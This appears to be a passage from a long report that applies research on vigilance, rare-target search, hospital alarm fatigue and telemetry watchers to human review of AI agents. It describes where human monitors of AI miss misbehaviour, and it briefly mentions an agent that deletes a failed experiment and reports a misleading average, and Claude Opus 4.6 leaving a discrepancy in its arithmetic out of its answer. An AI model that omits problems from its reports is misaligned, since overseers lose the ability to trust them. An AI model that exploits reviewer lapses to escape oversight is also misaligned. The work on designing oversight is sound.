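In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani proposed a method that shows people signals of many different strengths and plots how often they report each strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, by Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, explains how to read the curve. A stricter criterion moves it sideways, because a signal has to be stronger before people report it. Lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses in attention lower its top, because people miss even the strongest signals, and guesses during lapses raise its bottom.

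Most results from this method point to stricter criteria and lapses:

- Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), in *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, repeated an earlier experiment online. The evidence was decisive for more lapses, strong for a stricter criterion and very weak for lower sensitivity.
- Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, registered their plans in advance and found that the criterion and lapses explained most of the decline.
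- *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people with 40 images a minute and added visual noise, conditions meant to encourage a loss of sensitivity. It found decisive evidence against one. It also traced an apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified model.

Overlapping groups of researchers ran these studies using similar visual tasks, so the studies are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated experiments. But a different group, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), used another kind of task and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. Other researchers applied the curves to a large existing dataset in which a standard measure had shown falling sensitivity, and found lapses instead. Klein and Feltmate accept that many reported losses could be artefacts, but consider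 it unwarranted to rule out real losses in every situation. They recommend repeating the older comparisons of tasks, including those in the See meta-analysis, with methods that avoid these artefacts.

The recent results suggest that people monitoring an AI model are likely to start missing cheating before they lose the ability to recognise it. An hour into a shift, a reviewer may want more evidence before raising an alarm, or may look straight at the cheating and miss it because their mind has wandered.

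### A monitoring task with numbers

Gyles and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to reading than most vigilance tasks. They asked 200 people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, the screen showed four new three-digit numbers, each representing activity on a server. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, but individual numbers varied so much that people had to judge the four together. One display in five was malicious, and the session lasted 12 minutes.

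The hit rate barely changed. The model's estimates suggest that lapses rose from 5% to 7% of displays between the first and last four minutes, while people became slightly better at judging the average, and the two changes largely cancelled out. The criterion also held steady. Gyles and colleagues suspect this was because people could remember 500 as a dividing line, but a reviewer of reasoning traces has no such number.

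Performance was steady but not good. People caught about 76% of malicious displays but also flagged about 30% of normal ones, so roughly six in ten of their reports were false alarms. They rated the mental effort at 80 out of 100.

People may also be less steady at work than they were in this experiment. It was short, and the researchers excluded 20 people whose d′ was below 0.25 in any of the three four-minute blocks. That rule removes people who misunderstood the task, but also anyone whose attention would have collapsed near the end. Signals were also common, and Gyles and colleagues contrast their result with a digit task in which at most 2% of items were signals and the hit rate fell by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six. Several versions in another set of digit tasks, with signals at 10% or below, showed a drop of at least 10 points between the first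 and second 20-minute blocks.

*Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues) found a clear decline among 56 people when targets made up 10%, 15% or 20% of items, so prevalence can't be the whole explanation. The kind of judgement must matter as well. None of these experiments used continuous prose, so they don't show how quickly a reader of model reasoning would decline. A cautious developer would plan for a range of outcomes, from no visible change to missing a third of all signals within minutes.

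### Does the decline happen at work?

Critics often object that these experiments exaggerate the problem. Participants are usually volunteers with little training and nothing at stake, and they watch for something meaningless. Klein and Feltmate agree that much of the research seems unrealistic. To get better measurements, researchers have also added items that are easily mistaken for the signal or asked for a confidence rating after every item, which makes the task even less like a real job.

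Some laboratory results support the objection. By 1971, the British psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded that detection doesn't decline when signals stay in view until someone notices them. Training can help too. After several hundred practice trials, people in Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider's research recognised the target automatically, and their performance remained stable throughout the watch.

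The main reply is that the problem came from a real job, in which radar observers missed submarines despite their training and strong motives. Gyles and colleagues also cite two studies that found the decline in more realistic tasks. Adams's work with complex displays showed that a hit rate can stay stable for hours and still be too low.

For AI monitoring, the answer probably depends on how the AI's work is shown to the reviewer. An alert that stays in a queue until someone opens it resembles Broadbent's lasting signals, while a sentence that scrolls off a live display resembles Mackworth's skipped step, unless the reviewer can scroll back. Automatic recognition seems less likely to help, because misbehaviour takes many forms.

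### When rarity alone causes misses

In prevalence experiments, people usually search a series of separate images rather than keep a continuous watch. For each image, they say whether it contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues began this line of research with an experiment, published in 2005, that varied how often the target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Researchers have since found the same effect with letters, driving hazards, moving displays, skin lesions and mammograms.

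Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites work by Karla Evans and colleagues that found this in trained radiologists, and by Wolfe and colleagues that found it in airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) gives miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, in settings where as few as 0.3% of cases contain a target. These extremes also reflect how hard the targets were to see, so they don't isolate the effect of rarity. Misses rose more than fourfold in the controlled comparison, which is a better guide to that effect.

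If misses and false alarms matter equally, the formula for the best criterion predicts an even larger rise in misses. Someone who misses 7% of targets and wrongly flags 7% of harmless images at 50% prevalence should miss about half of the targets at 1% prevalence, compared with the 30% that Wolfe's searchers missed.

People may also miss rare signals for reasons other than a stricter criterion. In an ordinary search, they might give up sooner when they rarely find anything. That can't fully explain the effect in moving displays, where *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) instead attributes it to the amount of evidence an item needs before the searcher picks it out. A reviewer who watches a live stream to the end could therefore still fail to notice what was there. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*,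 Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, the prevalence effect and the vigilance decrement share a cause, even though one depends on rarity and the other on time.

Real misbehaviour by AI agents may be much rarer than the targets in these experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) gives a prevalence well below 1% for cancer screening and airport baggage checks. In the earlier example of a company with ten bad transcripts in a million a day, the prevalence is 0.001%, a thousand times lower than in Wolfe's rarest condition. Extrapolating that far can't give an exact miss rate, but there is no reason to expect it to be below 30%.

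### Breaks, feedback and training

Breaks are the best-supported remedy for the vigilance decrement. When Mackworth's watchers rested for half an hour after their first half-hour of watching, their performance recovered completely. Much shorter breaks can also help. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock-like device while responding to flashes of light. Their detection fell much less, and their responses to the flashes slowed much less, when they were interrupted for 30 seconds every five minutes.

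A 30-second pause every five minutes also takes up only about a tenth of a reviewer's time, while Mackworth's schedule of alternating half-hours of watching and rest takes up half. Under his schedule, a company that needs 70 reviewers watching at all times, as in the earlier example, would need 140 people on hand.

The same evidence supports shorter shifts, but most of the decline occurs within half an hour. Fifteen-minute shifts would avoid up to half of it. Frequent changes create a problem in live monitoring that they didn't in the clock test, because a new watcher doesn't know what happened earlier in the run. Someone who takes over after the agent has deleted a failed experiment has no reason to question the average the agent reports. Changing watchers between runs avoids this, as does pausing the agent during the break, if the task can wait.

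In Mackworth's tests, feedback also reduced or removed the decline. Feedback is easy to give in a laboratory because the experimenter knows when each signal appeared. A company may never discover what its reviewers missed, so to give them feedback it would need cases whose answers it already knows, such as planted ones (a later section covers trials of these).

The prevalence effect has proved harder to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having people search in pairs, forcing them to respond more slowly, and mixing in other targets that appeared more often. Only one attempt raised the hit rate for rare targets. It inserted short bursts of common targets with feedback between longer periods of rare targets without feedback. It also raised the false-alarm rate, which suggests that people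 had at least partly relaxed their criterion. That trade-off may suit a developer who considers a miss much worse than a wasted check and has enough reviewers to handle the extra alerts.

More recent experiments have found other partial remedies. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports benefits from both methods in its title, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that rewards help. False feedback would be awkward to use at work, since reviewers who discovered it might stop believing any feedback they received. Rewards involve no deception, but a company can only reward catches it can verify, and honest reviewers may go weeks without anything to catch.

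Initial training can shift expectations too. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who practised with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who practised with rare ones, whatever the prevalence in the later test. New reviewers could therefore train on transcripts with plenty of real misbehaviour before they move on to ordinary traffic. Craig's account suggests a limit to this, because people report signals less often as they learn how rare they are, and a reviewer could learn that from a month of harmless transcripts.

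## Field studies of alarm fatigue in hospitals and security teams

Few people at work today watch a display and wait for something to happen, as Mackworth's watchers did, though a later section covers hospital staff who watch screens all day. In hospitals and computer security teams, software does most of the monitoring and raises an alarm when something matches a rule. A company that sends its reviewers alerts about AI agents uses the same arrangement. Most alarms need no action, so people respond more slowly or stop responding, which researchers call alarm fatigue.

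### Alarms in five intensive-care units

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, throughout March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The units had 77 beds, about 66 of them occupied on an average day, and treated 461 people that month.

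The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms. About 1.15 million were for heart rhythm, 0.61 million for vital signs outside their limits, and 0.79 million for technical problems such as a disconnected sensor. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 also made a sound, an average of 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

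Four nurses with doctorates then checked all 12,671 alarms of six rhythm types that the hospital considered important enough to sound aloud. Of these, 88.8% were false, meaning that the heart had not done what the alarm reported. One patient with an unusual heart trace supplied 45% of the alarms checked, so the overall figure depends heavily on that patient. The false alarm rate ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, to 97% for a slow ventricular rhythm.

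Even a true alarm may need no action. Of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly heart rhythm, 502 were true, but 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device automatically ended each episode. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, when guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Excluding those 334 alarms, about one in 300 was an emergency, and nurses couldn't tell which alarms were emergencies without checking.

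Many alarms came from settings that nobody had adjusted. One patient had a persistently irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the hospital's upper alarm limit was 130. The monitor raised 211 alarms an hour for six days, nearly all for an irregular or fast heartbeat. An AI monitor could similarly raise repeated alarms about an agent whose ordinary job looks suspicious, such as one that deletes old files all day.

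### Deaths after missed alarms

*Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, covers 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 suffered permanent loss of function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. The alert lists alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor, but staff had also wrongly turned alarms off in 36 cases, the alarm system was missing or inadequate in 30, and the sound didn't reach all areas in 25.

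One reported death was that of a 60-year-old man with a head injury. His monitor signalled that his heart rate was rising and his blood oxygen was falling, but staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. By then he had irreversible brain damage.

Nobody knows how many such deaths occur. Reporting is mostly voluntary, and the Joint Commission warns against inferring rates or trends from its figures. It also cites 566 alarm-related deaths in a US Food and Drug Administration database between January 2005 and June 2010. For the same period, ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, counts 216 manufacturer reports of such deaths. The database also takes reports from hospitals, which may explain the difference. Neither count measures how likely a nurse is to miss an important alarm, which researchers have to estimate by watching nurses at work.

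### Timing nurses' responses

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours, using up to six cameras in each patient's room. When an alarm that could signal an emergency went off with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They compared this time with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours. An alarm was non-actionable if it did not lead to treatment or a consultation and should not have. Only 13% of alarms about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1% on an ordinary ward.

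| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model, and the pattern in the raw data is less consistent. On the ward, the median response was faster after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes after 80 or more alarms, compared with at least 18 minutes after fewer than 30.

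The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. A nurse who had just checked on a child whose sensor kept slipping might also have had good reason to wait. A later video study by the same group found no link between response time and non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* does show a difference by workload, with response times of 3.5 minutes for nurses with one patient and 10.6 minutes for those with more. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which would triple them over eight hours if the increases compound.

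Bonafide and colleagues concluded that nurses use rules of thumb to judge which alarms are life-threatening, and suggested that years of useless alarms may affect their responses more than those from the last two hours. If so, a quiet afternoon would not restore the attention of a reviewer who has spent months closing false alerts. However, *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers still disagree about how to measure alarm fatigue and have not established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

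### Too many alarms or too little trust

People could respond less to alarms because they have too much to do, or because they have learned that most alarms are worthless. Hiring more staff would relieve the overload but would not restore people's trust in the alarms.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined these explanations using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, software showed them about 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine or a cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted about one reminder in five. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a rate of 20% would become 14%. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase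 in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

Workload therefore explains little here. The effect of repeats fits a loss of trust, because a second identical reminder rarely contains anything new, while the effect of several reminders in one visit fits either explanation. Clinicians also did not simply get used to reminders over time. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccines was accepted less often after an early peak, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

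The drug warnings are less informative, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further. After overriding a warning once, clinicians overrode 99.9% of its repeats. Many of those overrides may have been correct, since doctors often have information about a patient that the software lacks, and the study could not separate correct overrides from incorrect ones.

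Other evidence suggests that trust matters too. An expert quoted in Relias Media's *ED Accreditation Update* said staff still answer ventilator alarms because those alarms are rarely false. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interviewee said the alerts in the hospital's record system were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them and, as a result, didn't feel fatigued. A company that asked its reviewers how tired they were of alerts could therefore overlook those who had stopped taking them seriously.

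### Crying wolf in the laboratory

People exposed to many false alarms quickly learn to ignore alarms or respond to them more slowly, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Experiments can separate the effect of lost trust from the effect of overload by changing the share of alarms that are real while keeping the total number the same.

James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true, a habit known as probability matching. This is a poor strategy if all the alarms look alike, because someone who answers one alarm in ten when one in ten is real will catch only a tenth of the emergencies. By the formula for the best criterion, that person should answer every alarm if a missed emergency would do enough harm, and otherwise none. Users who approve an AI agent's requests all day may also stop checking them, as a later section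 describes.

Trust in an alarm system takes two forms. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when it is silent. In a 2007 experiment, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley found that false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, while missed signals seemed to reduce only reliance. False alarms also hurt people's overall performance more than missed signals did.

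People in such experiments who stop relying on the alarm can check the raw display themselves, but reviewers responsible for a million transcripts a day can't check them all. When the monitor raises no alert, they have to rely on it whether they trust it or not. Since they see false alarms but seldom hear of misses, they could easily close real alerts too quickly while assuming that every run without an alert was harmless.

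### What 70% reliability means

Also in 2007, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies of imperfect automated aids. They estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability fell below about 70%. Reliability is the share of all cases the aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no alert. The 70% figure is an average across tasks, and reliability mattered more when people were busy with other work.

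The threshold is of little use for judging alerts about very rare events, because almost any monitor passes it. The monitor in the earlier example of a million transcripts a day judges 99% of them correctly, but fewer than 0.1% of its alerts are real.

Requiring 70% of alerts to be real would also be a mistake. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, only 6% of the example monitor's alerts are real, but a team that reads all 106 of the day's alerts can find six of its ten real cases. If the team read 106 random transcripts a day, it would find a real case about once every two and a half years. Participants in the laboratory could do the task without the aid, so an unreliable aid could leave them worse off than having none. Without the monitor, a team with a million transcripts a day would leave nearly all of them unread.

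### Security analysts

Security analysts' work is closer to monitoring AI agents, because they read computer logs for signs that someone is hiding an intention. They usually work in a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's networks around the clock. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people from these centres and interviewed 21 from seven of them. Nine of the 20 survey respondents worked in teams that received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. Others worked in teams of fewer than 20 analysts that received more than 100,000. If each analyst in one of these smaller teams worked eight hours and the team opened every alert, they would have less than six seconds for each one. In practice, software groups and filters the alerts first.

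The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate. Most of those alarms were what analysts call benign triggers, where the activity matches the rule exactly but has a legitimate purpose. One customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off, because a real attack would match it too. A monitor for AI agents would have a similar problem with the deleted experiment described earlier.

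Enough of these alarms can hide a real attack. In 2013, a new detection tool at the US retailer Target flagged software that thieves were using to steal customers' card details. The company's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues explain that most centres avoid automatic responses because a false alarm could interrupt the business. AI companies also have to decide whether an alert should stop an agent before anyone has read the alert.

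Researchers disagree about how much false alarms trouble analysts. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, found that the staff they interviewed didn't consider false positives a major issue. In Alahmadi and colleagues' survey, 12 people agreed that the number of alerts was overwhelming and four disagreed. Some of the conflict may come from how analysts define false positives, since those who don't count benign triggers will report fewer. Both studies are small and record opinions.

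Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed four years of alert logs from the security centre that protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre received 115 million network alerts in that time, or about 79,000 a day. Slides by Yang (2024) add that it recorded 227 real attacks between 2002 and 2022, roughly 11 a year. At that rate, there was about one attack for every 2.5 million alerts. A single attack can set off many alerts, so the share of alerts connected with an attack would be higher, but real attacks are clearly rare.

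In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 analysts at a European security operations centre six cases based on alarms from their own systems, and asked them to say whether each was a true or false alarm and why. The analysts were right 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. More experienced or confident analysts didn't explain the alarms more accurately. Some complained of missing information although they had all the necessary tools.

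A reviewer of AI agents who flags the right run for the wrong reason may still prevent immediate harm, but could send the developers looking for the wrong fault. The 83% is probably also higher than analysts would manage in ordinary work, because those in the study knew that someone was studying their answers and had six cases to judge instead of a day's queue.

### Programmes that reduce alarms

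Hospitals usually start by finding out where the alarms come from. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, observers counted 751 audible alarms in ten hours and traced 75% of them to vital-sign monitors. Blood oxygen alarms were the most frequent type. Most of these were low-priority warnings, and two thirds of those warnings ended without anyone silencing them.

Some changes remove a whole category of alarm. After the San Francisco study, the hospital replaced alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which needs no treatment, with silent text. Drew and colleagues expected this to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, only about 1% of the total. They also describe a project elsewhere that gave the same alarm the highest priority to make sure nurses looked at it.

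Delaying alarms can reduce their number much more. In a Kenyan neonatal unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026). A study that Drew and colleagues cite estimated that waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 before sounding an alarm could cut alarms by 70%. That estimate came from old recordings, so it couldn't show whether the wait would have harmed any patient. For ventricular tachycardia, Drew and colleagues favoured a delay of 10 seconds, which would have removed 85% of the true alarms. They rejected 30 seconds as too extreme because every episode that lasted that long was an emergency.

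Delays would be riskier for probe scores, because the only evidence of misbehaviour may be a spike lasting a few tokens. Merging repeated alerts about the same run looks safer, provided that a new kind of misbehaviour in that run still triggers its own alert. The results from primary care support merging.

The largest reduction in alarms was at Johns Hopkins Hospital, which cut them by up to 74% in some areas, according to *Teen's death, $6 million settlement put the spotlight on alarm fatigue*. Changes in how staff respond have been smaller. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate for drug alerts fell from 93% to 86% after it retired the irrelevant ones. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive-care nurses received a manual on handling alarms, and the share they dealt with effectively rose from 39% to 47%,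 though they still silenced, ignored or delayed responding to more than half.

Little is known about whether reducing alarms benefits patients. Programmes often change several things at once, and deaths from missed alarms are too rare for one hospital to detect an improvement quickly. In the San Francisco units, 17 of the 461 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month, and a missed alarm would explain only some such events. Hospitals can't stage emergencies in real patients to test whether nurses respond faster with fewer alarms, but an AI company can run an equivalent test by planting artificial cases among its alerts before and after a change and counting how many its reviewers catch.

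## Studies of one person supervising many streams

A company that monitored its AI agents in real time would probably ask each reviewer to cover several at once. Hospitals have staffed a similar job for decades. In telemetry, many patients outside intensive care wear a small transmitter that sends their heart trace to a central bank of screens. A telemetry watcher, often a technician, follows dozens of traces and phones a nurse when one looks dangerous. Sandau and Funk (2019), in *What Happened on Telemetry?*, cite a US survey in which 61% of respondents worked in hospitals with such watchers, and 62% of those respondents said the watchers sat away from the ward.

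Telemetry is easier to follow than a model's reasoning. A trained person can take in a heart trace at a glance, the trace moves at about one beat a second, and textbooks describe the dangerous patterns. Someone watching 48 patients can give each one 1.25 seconds a minute, which is long enough to glance at a trace. An average reader gets through five words in that time. A reviewer of reasoning traces would therefore probably do worse than a telemetry watcher with the same number of streams.

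### A simulated cardiac arrest

*Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (Segall, Hobbs and colleagues, 2015) tested how many patients one person can watch. The study randomly assigned 42 telemetry technicians and cardiac nurses to monitor 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The screens showed recordings of real patients and one simulated patient, whose heart at some point went into ventricular fibrillation and stopped pumping. Participants also documented events and made phone calls, as they would at work.

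The more patients people watched, the longer they took to report the arrest. The researchers had set a goal of 20 seconds, and people watching 48 patients missed it significantly more often than any other group, including those watching 40. People also did worse on less critical events as they watched more patients.

Because the researchers assigned the loads at random, the slower responses can't be due to hospitals giving the longest lists to their weakest watchers. The trial is less useful for setting an exact limit, because each group had only eight or nine people and each person saw one arrest. A few slow responses could have made a load of 48 look much worse than a load of 40. The task was also easier than work on a ward. Many watchers work 12-hour shifts, three times as long as the session, and these participants knew they were in an experiment. Ventricular fibrillation is also easy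 to see, since it turns a regular trace into a scribble. There was no such visual cue when Claude Opus 4.6 left the discrepancy in its arithmetic out of its answer.

### From the screen to the bedside

A watcher who sees an emergency still has to get someone to act on it. For *Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time* (2022), Segall, Joines and colleagues staged dangerous heart rhythms on two wards in each of three working hospitals. They timed the watchers' responses in 62 simulations and the ward staff's responses in 128.

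Ward staff responded faster when the watchers sat on the ward than when they worked elsewhere, and more slowly when the nurses felt busier. Responses were also faster when the watcher's message went through an intermediary than when the watcher contacted the nurse directly. Despite the extra step, this may be because an intermediary is easier to reach than a nurse who is treating someone else. Experience made no difference to response times.

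These simulations involved real staff, phones and corridors, which a laboratory can't reproduce. But the hospitals had chosen their own arrangements, so wards with watchers on site may have differed from the others in ways that also affected speed. Segall and colleagues acknowledge that they could only partly separate the effects.

Sandau and Funk describe a patient who died even though the technician monitoring her noticed the problem. From another part of the hospital, he saw the 78-year-old woman's heartbeat slowing and phoned her ward. Her nurse was busy with another patient, so the technician waited on hold and watched her heart slow further and stop. He called again, but nobody answered. He wondered whether the staff were already with her or whether the trace was wrong. The nurse found her without a pulse during a routine check, and the staff could not revive her.

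A reviewer of AI agents could avoid much of this delay with a button that pauses the agent. A reviewer who must first find the engineer who owns the task would have the same problem as the hospital. A reviewer who sees only the stream would also share the technician's doubt, because they may not know that the user approved a suspicious command an hour earlier.

### Records from working hospitals

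Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group, has one of the largest telemetry operations on record. From March 2014 to April 2015, an off-site unit watched patients in its main hospital and three regional ones. Each technician had up to 48 patients, the load at which people in the 2015 trial did worst. Medical Xpress' *Study examines use of off-site monitoring of cardiac telemetry and clinical outcomes* (2016) summarises the results, which Daniel Cantillon and colleagues published. The unit covered 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications to the wards, about 1,000 a day. Emergency teams were called to 3,243 patients, of whom 979 had shown a change in heart rhythm or rate within the previous hour. Technicians had detected and correctly reported 772 of these changes, or 79%.

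This hit rate comes from nearly a thousand real emergencies, far more than in any simulation. It may still be too high, because patients were counted only if someone called an emergency team, and a technician's warning could itself prompt that call. If a technician overlooked a dangerous rhythm and it passed without a call, it wasn't recorded as a miss.

To reach 79%, the technicians sent about 197,000 notifications about heart rhythm or circulation, 48% of their total. That is about 255 for every emergency they correctly reported. Some of the other notifications presumably helped nurses with smaller problems.

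In Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives*, Cantillon says that about one in four patients the technicians called about would have a cardiac arrest. That figure covers only the 105 patients for whom technicians called an emergency team directly. Of these, 27 had an arrest, and doctors restarted the hearts of 25 (93%). The article compares that rate with a national survival rate of about 24%, but a patient whose heart restarts may still die, and the technicians had picked out these 27 in advance.

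The title's claim that the unit saves lives goes beyond the evidence. There were 126 cardiac arrests in the 13 months before it opened and 122 in the 13 months after. The hospitals also introduced stricter rules about who needed monitoring, which cut the weekly number of monitored patients by 15.5%, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the watchers. It does suggest that the hospitals could monitor fewer people, from a distance, without an increase in arrests.

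An older study, published by Marjorie Funk and colleagues in 1997, came closer to doing so by comparing nine months with a watcher and nine months without one on the same 26-bed ward. Hoffman summarises it in *Are Dedicated Monitor Watchers Necessary?* The watchers were nurses with no other patients to look after. Funk and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths or transfers to intensive care between the two periods, which had 1,185 patients in one and 1,198 in the other.

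Only ten patients died in the two periods combined. To have a good chance of detecting a halved death rate, a study would need nearly 12,000 patients in each period, ten times as many as this one had. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether watchers prevent deaths.

More common events did differ. With a watcher, the ward recorded 73 sustained episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm, compared with 99 without one. It also recorded 101 slow rhythms that needed treatment, compared with 60. Hoffman suggests that watchers spotted early signs of the fast rhythm, which let staff prevent some episodes. The increase in slow rhythms could mean that watchers found cases that nurses would have missed. Counts like these can't distinguish an event that never happened from one that nobody saw. Similarly, if a company hired more reviewers and then found more misbehaviour, it couldn't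 tell from the count alone whether misbehaviour had increased or reviewers had caught more of it.

### Watchers who filter alarms

Many telemetry watchers mainly check the alerts that software raises. *Telemetry monitor watchers reduce bedside nurses' exposure to alarms* (Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a 545-bed hospital where two watchers shared up to 96 patients. Software raised 20,775 alerts in two months, about one every four minutes. Watchers stopped 87% before they reached a nurse, leaving nurses about 45 a day.

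The watchers had 15 seconds to dismiss an alert for a potentially lethal rhythm, 30 seconds for an extreme heart rate and 60 seconds for a loose wire or low battery. If they did nothing, the system sent the alert to the nurse's phone. A lapse in attention would send the nurse an unnecessary message, whereas in the clock test it meant a missed signal. An AI company could apply the same rule by pausing the agent when an alert goes unanswered, if it could tolerate the interruptions.

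Palchaudhuri and colleagues counted the alerts the watchers stopped but could not determine how many emergencies the watchers would have caught. During the two months, none of the alerts for the most dangerous rhythms led to a call for the resuscitation team, so the watchers were not tested on an emergency of that kind.

Cleveland Clinic later used software to direct its technicians' attention. In *Advanced Technology and Innovative Staffing Push the Envelope in Cardiac Monitoring*, Cantillon describes about a dozen technicians covering 1,100 to 1,200 patients, or nearly 100 each. An algorithm gives each patient a risk score based on why they are being monitored, how their vital signs compare with their own recent average, and which alarms have sounded. When the score passes a threshold, the patient's tile turns red and a technician opens the record. Cantillon says that up to a third or even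 half of red tiles need action, compared with under 1% of traditional alarms.

The reason for monitoring a patient helps predict the risk of an emergency. Cantillon, Burkle and colleagues (2019), in *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring*, found that emergency calls followed 6.9% of monitoring orders for blood clots in the veins or lungs, but only 1.3% of orders after heart surgery. An AI company could similarly give more attention to an agent with access to payroll than to one that formats slides.

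The number of patients per technician roughly doubled, but the technicians were no longer watching every trace. Cantillon estimated that the unit still failed to identify about 20% of deteriorating patients in advance. Even an alert technician may not look at a patient whose tile never turns red.

Staff training is another weak point. Mitchell, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening telemetry safety through standardized physiological parameter monitor technician education*, reviewed the research and found that technicians varied in how well they interpreted heart rhythms and checked alarms. The United States has no national training standard for the job. Reviewers of AI agents have even less guidance, because no textbook describes what deception looks like in a transcript.

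### How many agents one person can handle

A telemetry watcher can't change a patient's heartbeat, but a person in charge of AI agents can correct them, approve their plans or stop them. Engineers call this supervisory control: automated systems do the work, and a person sets goals, checks progress and steps in when needed. Researchers who study teams of robots estimate how many one person can supervise with a formula for fan-out (FO):

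FO = NT / IT + 1

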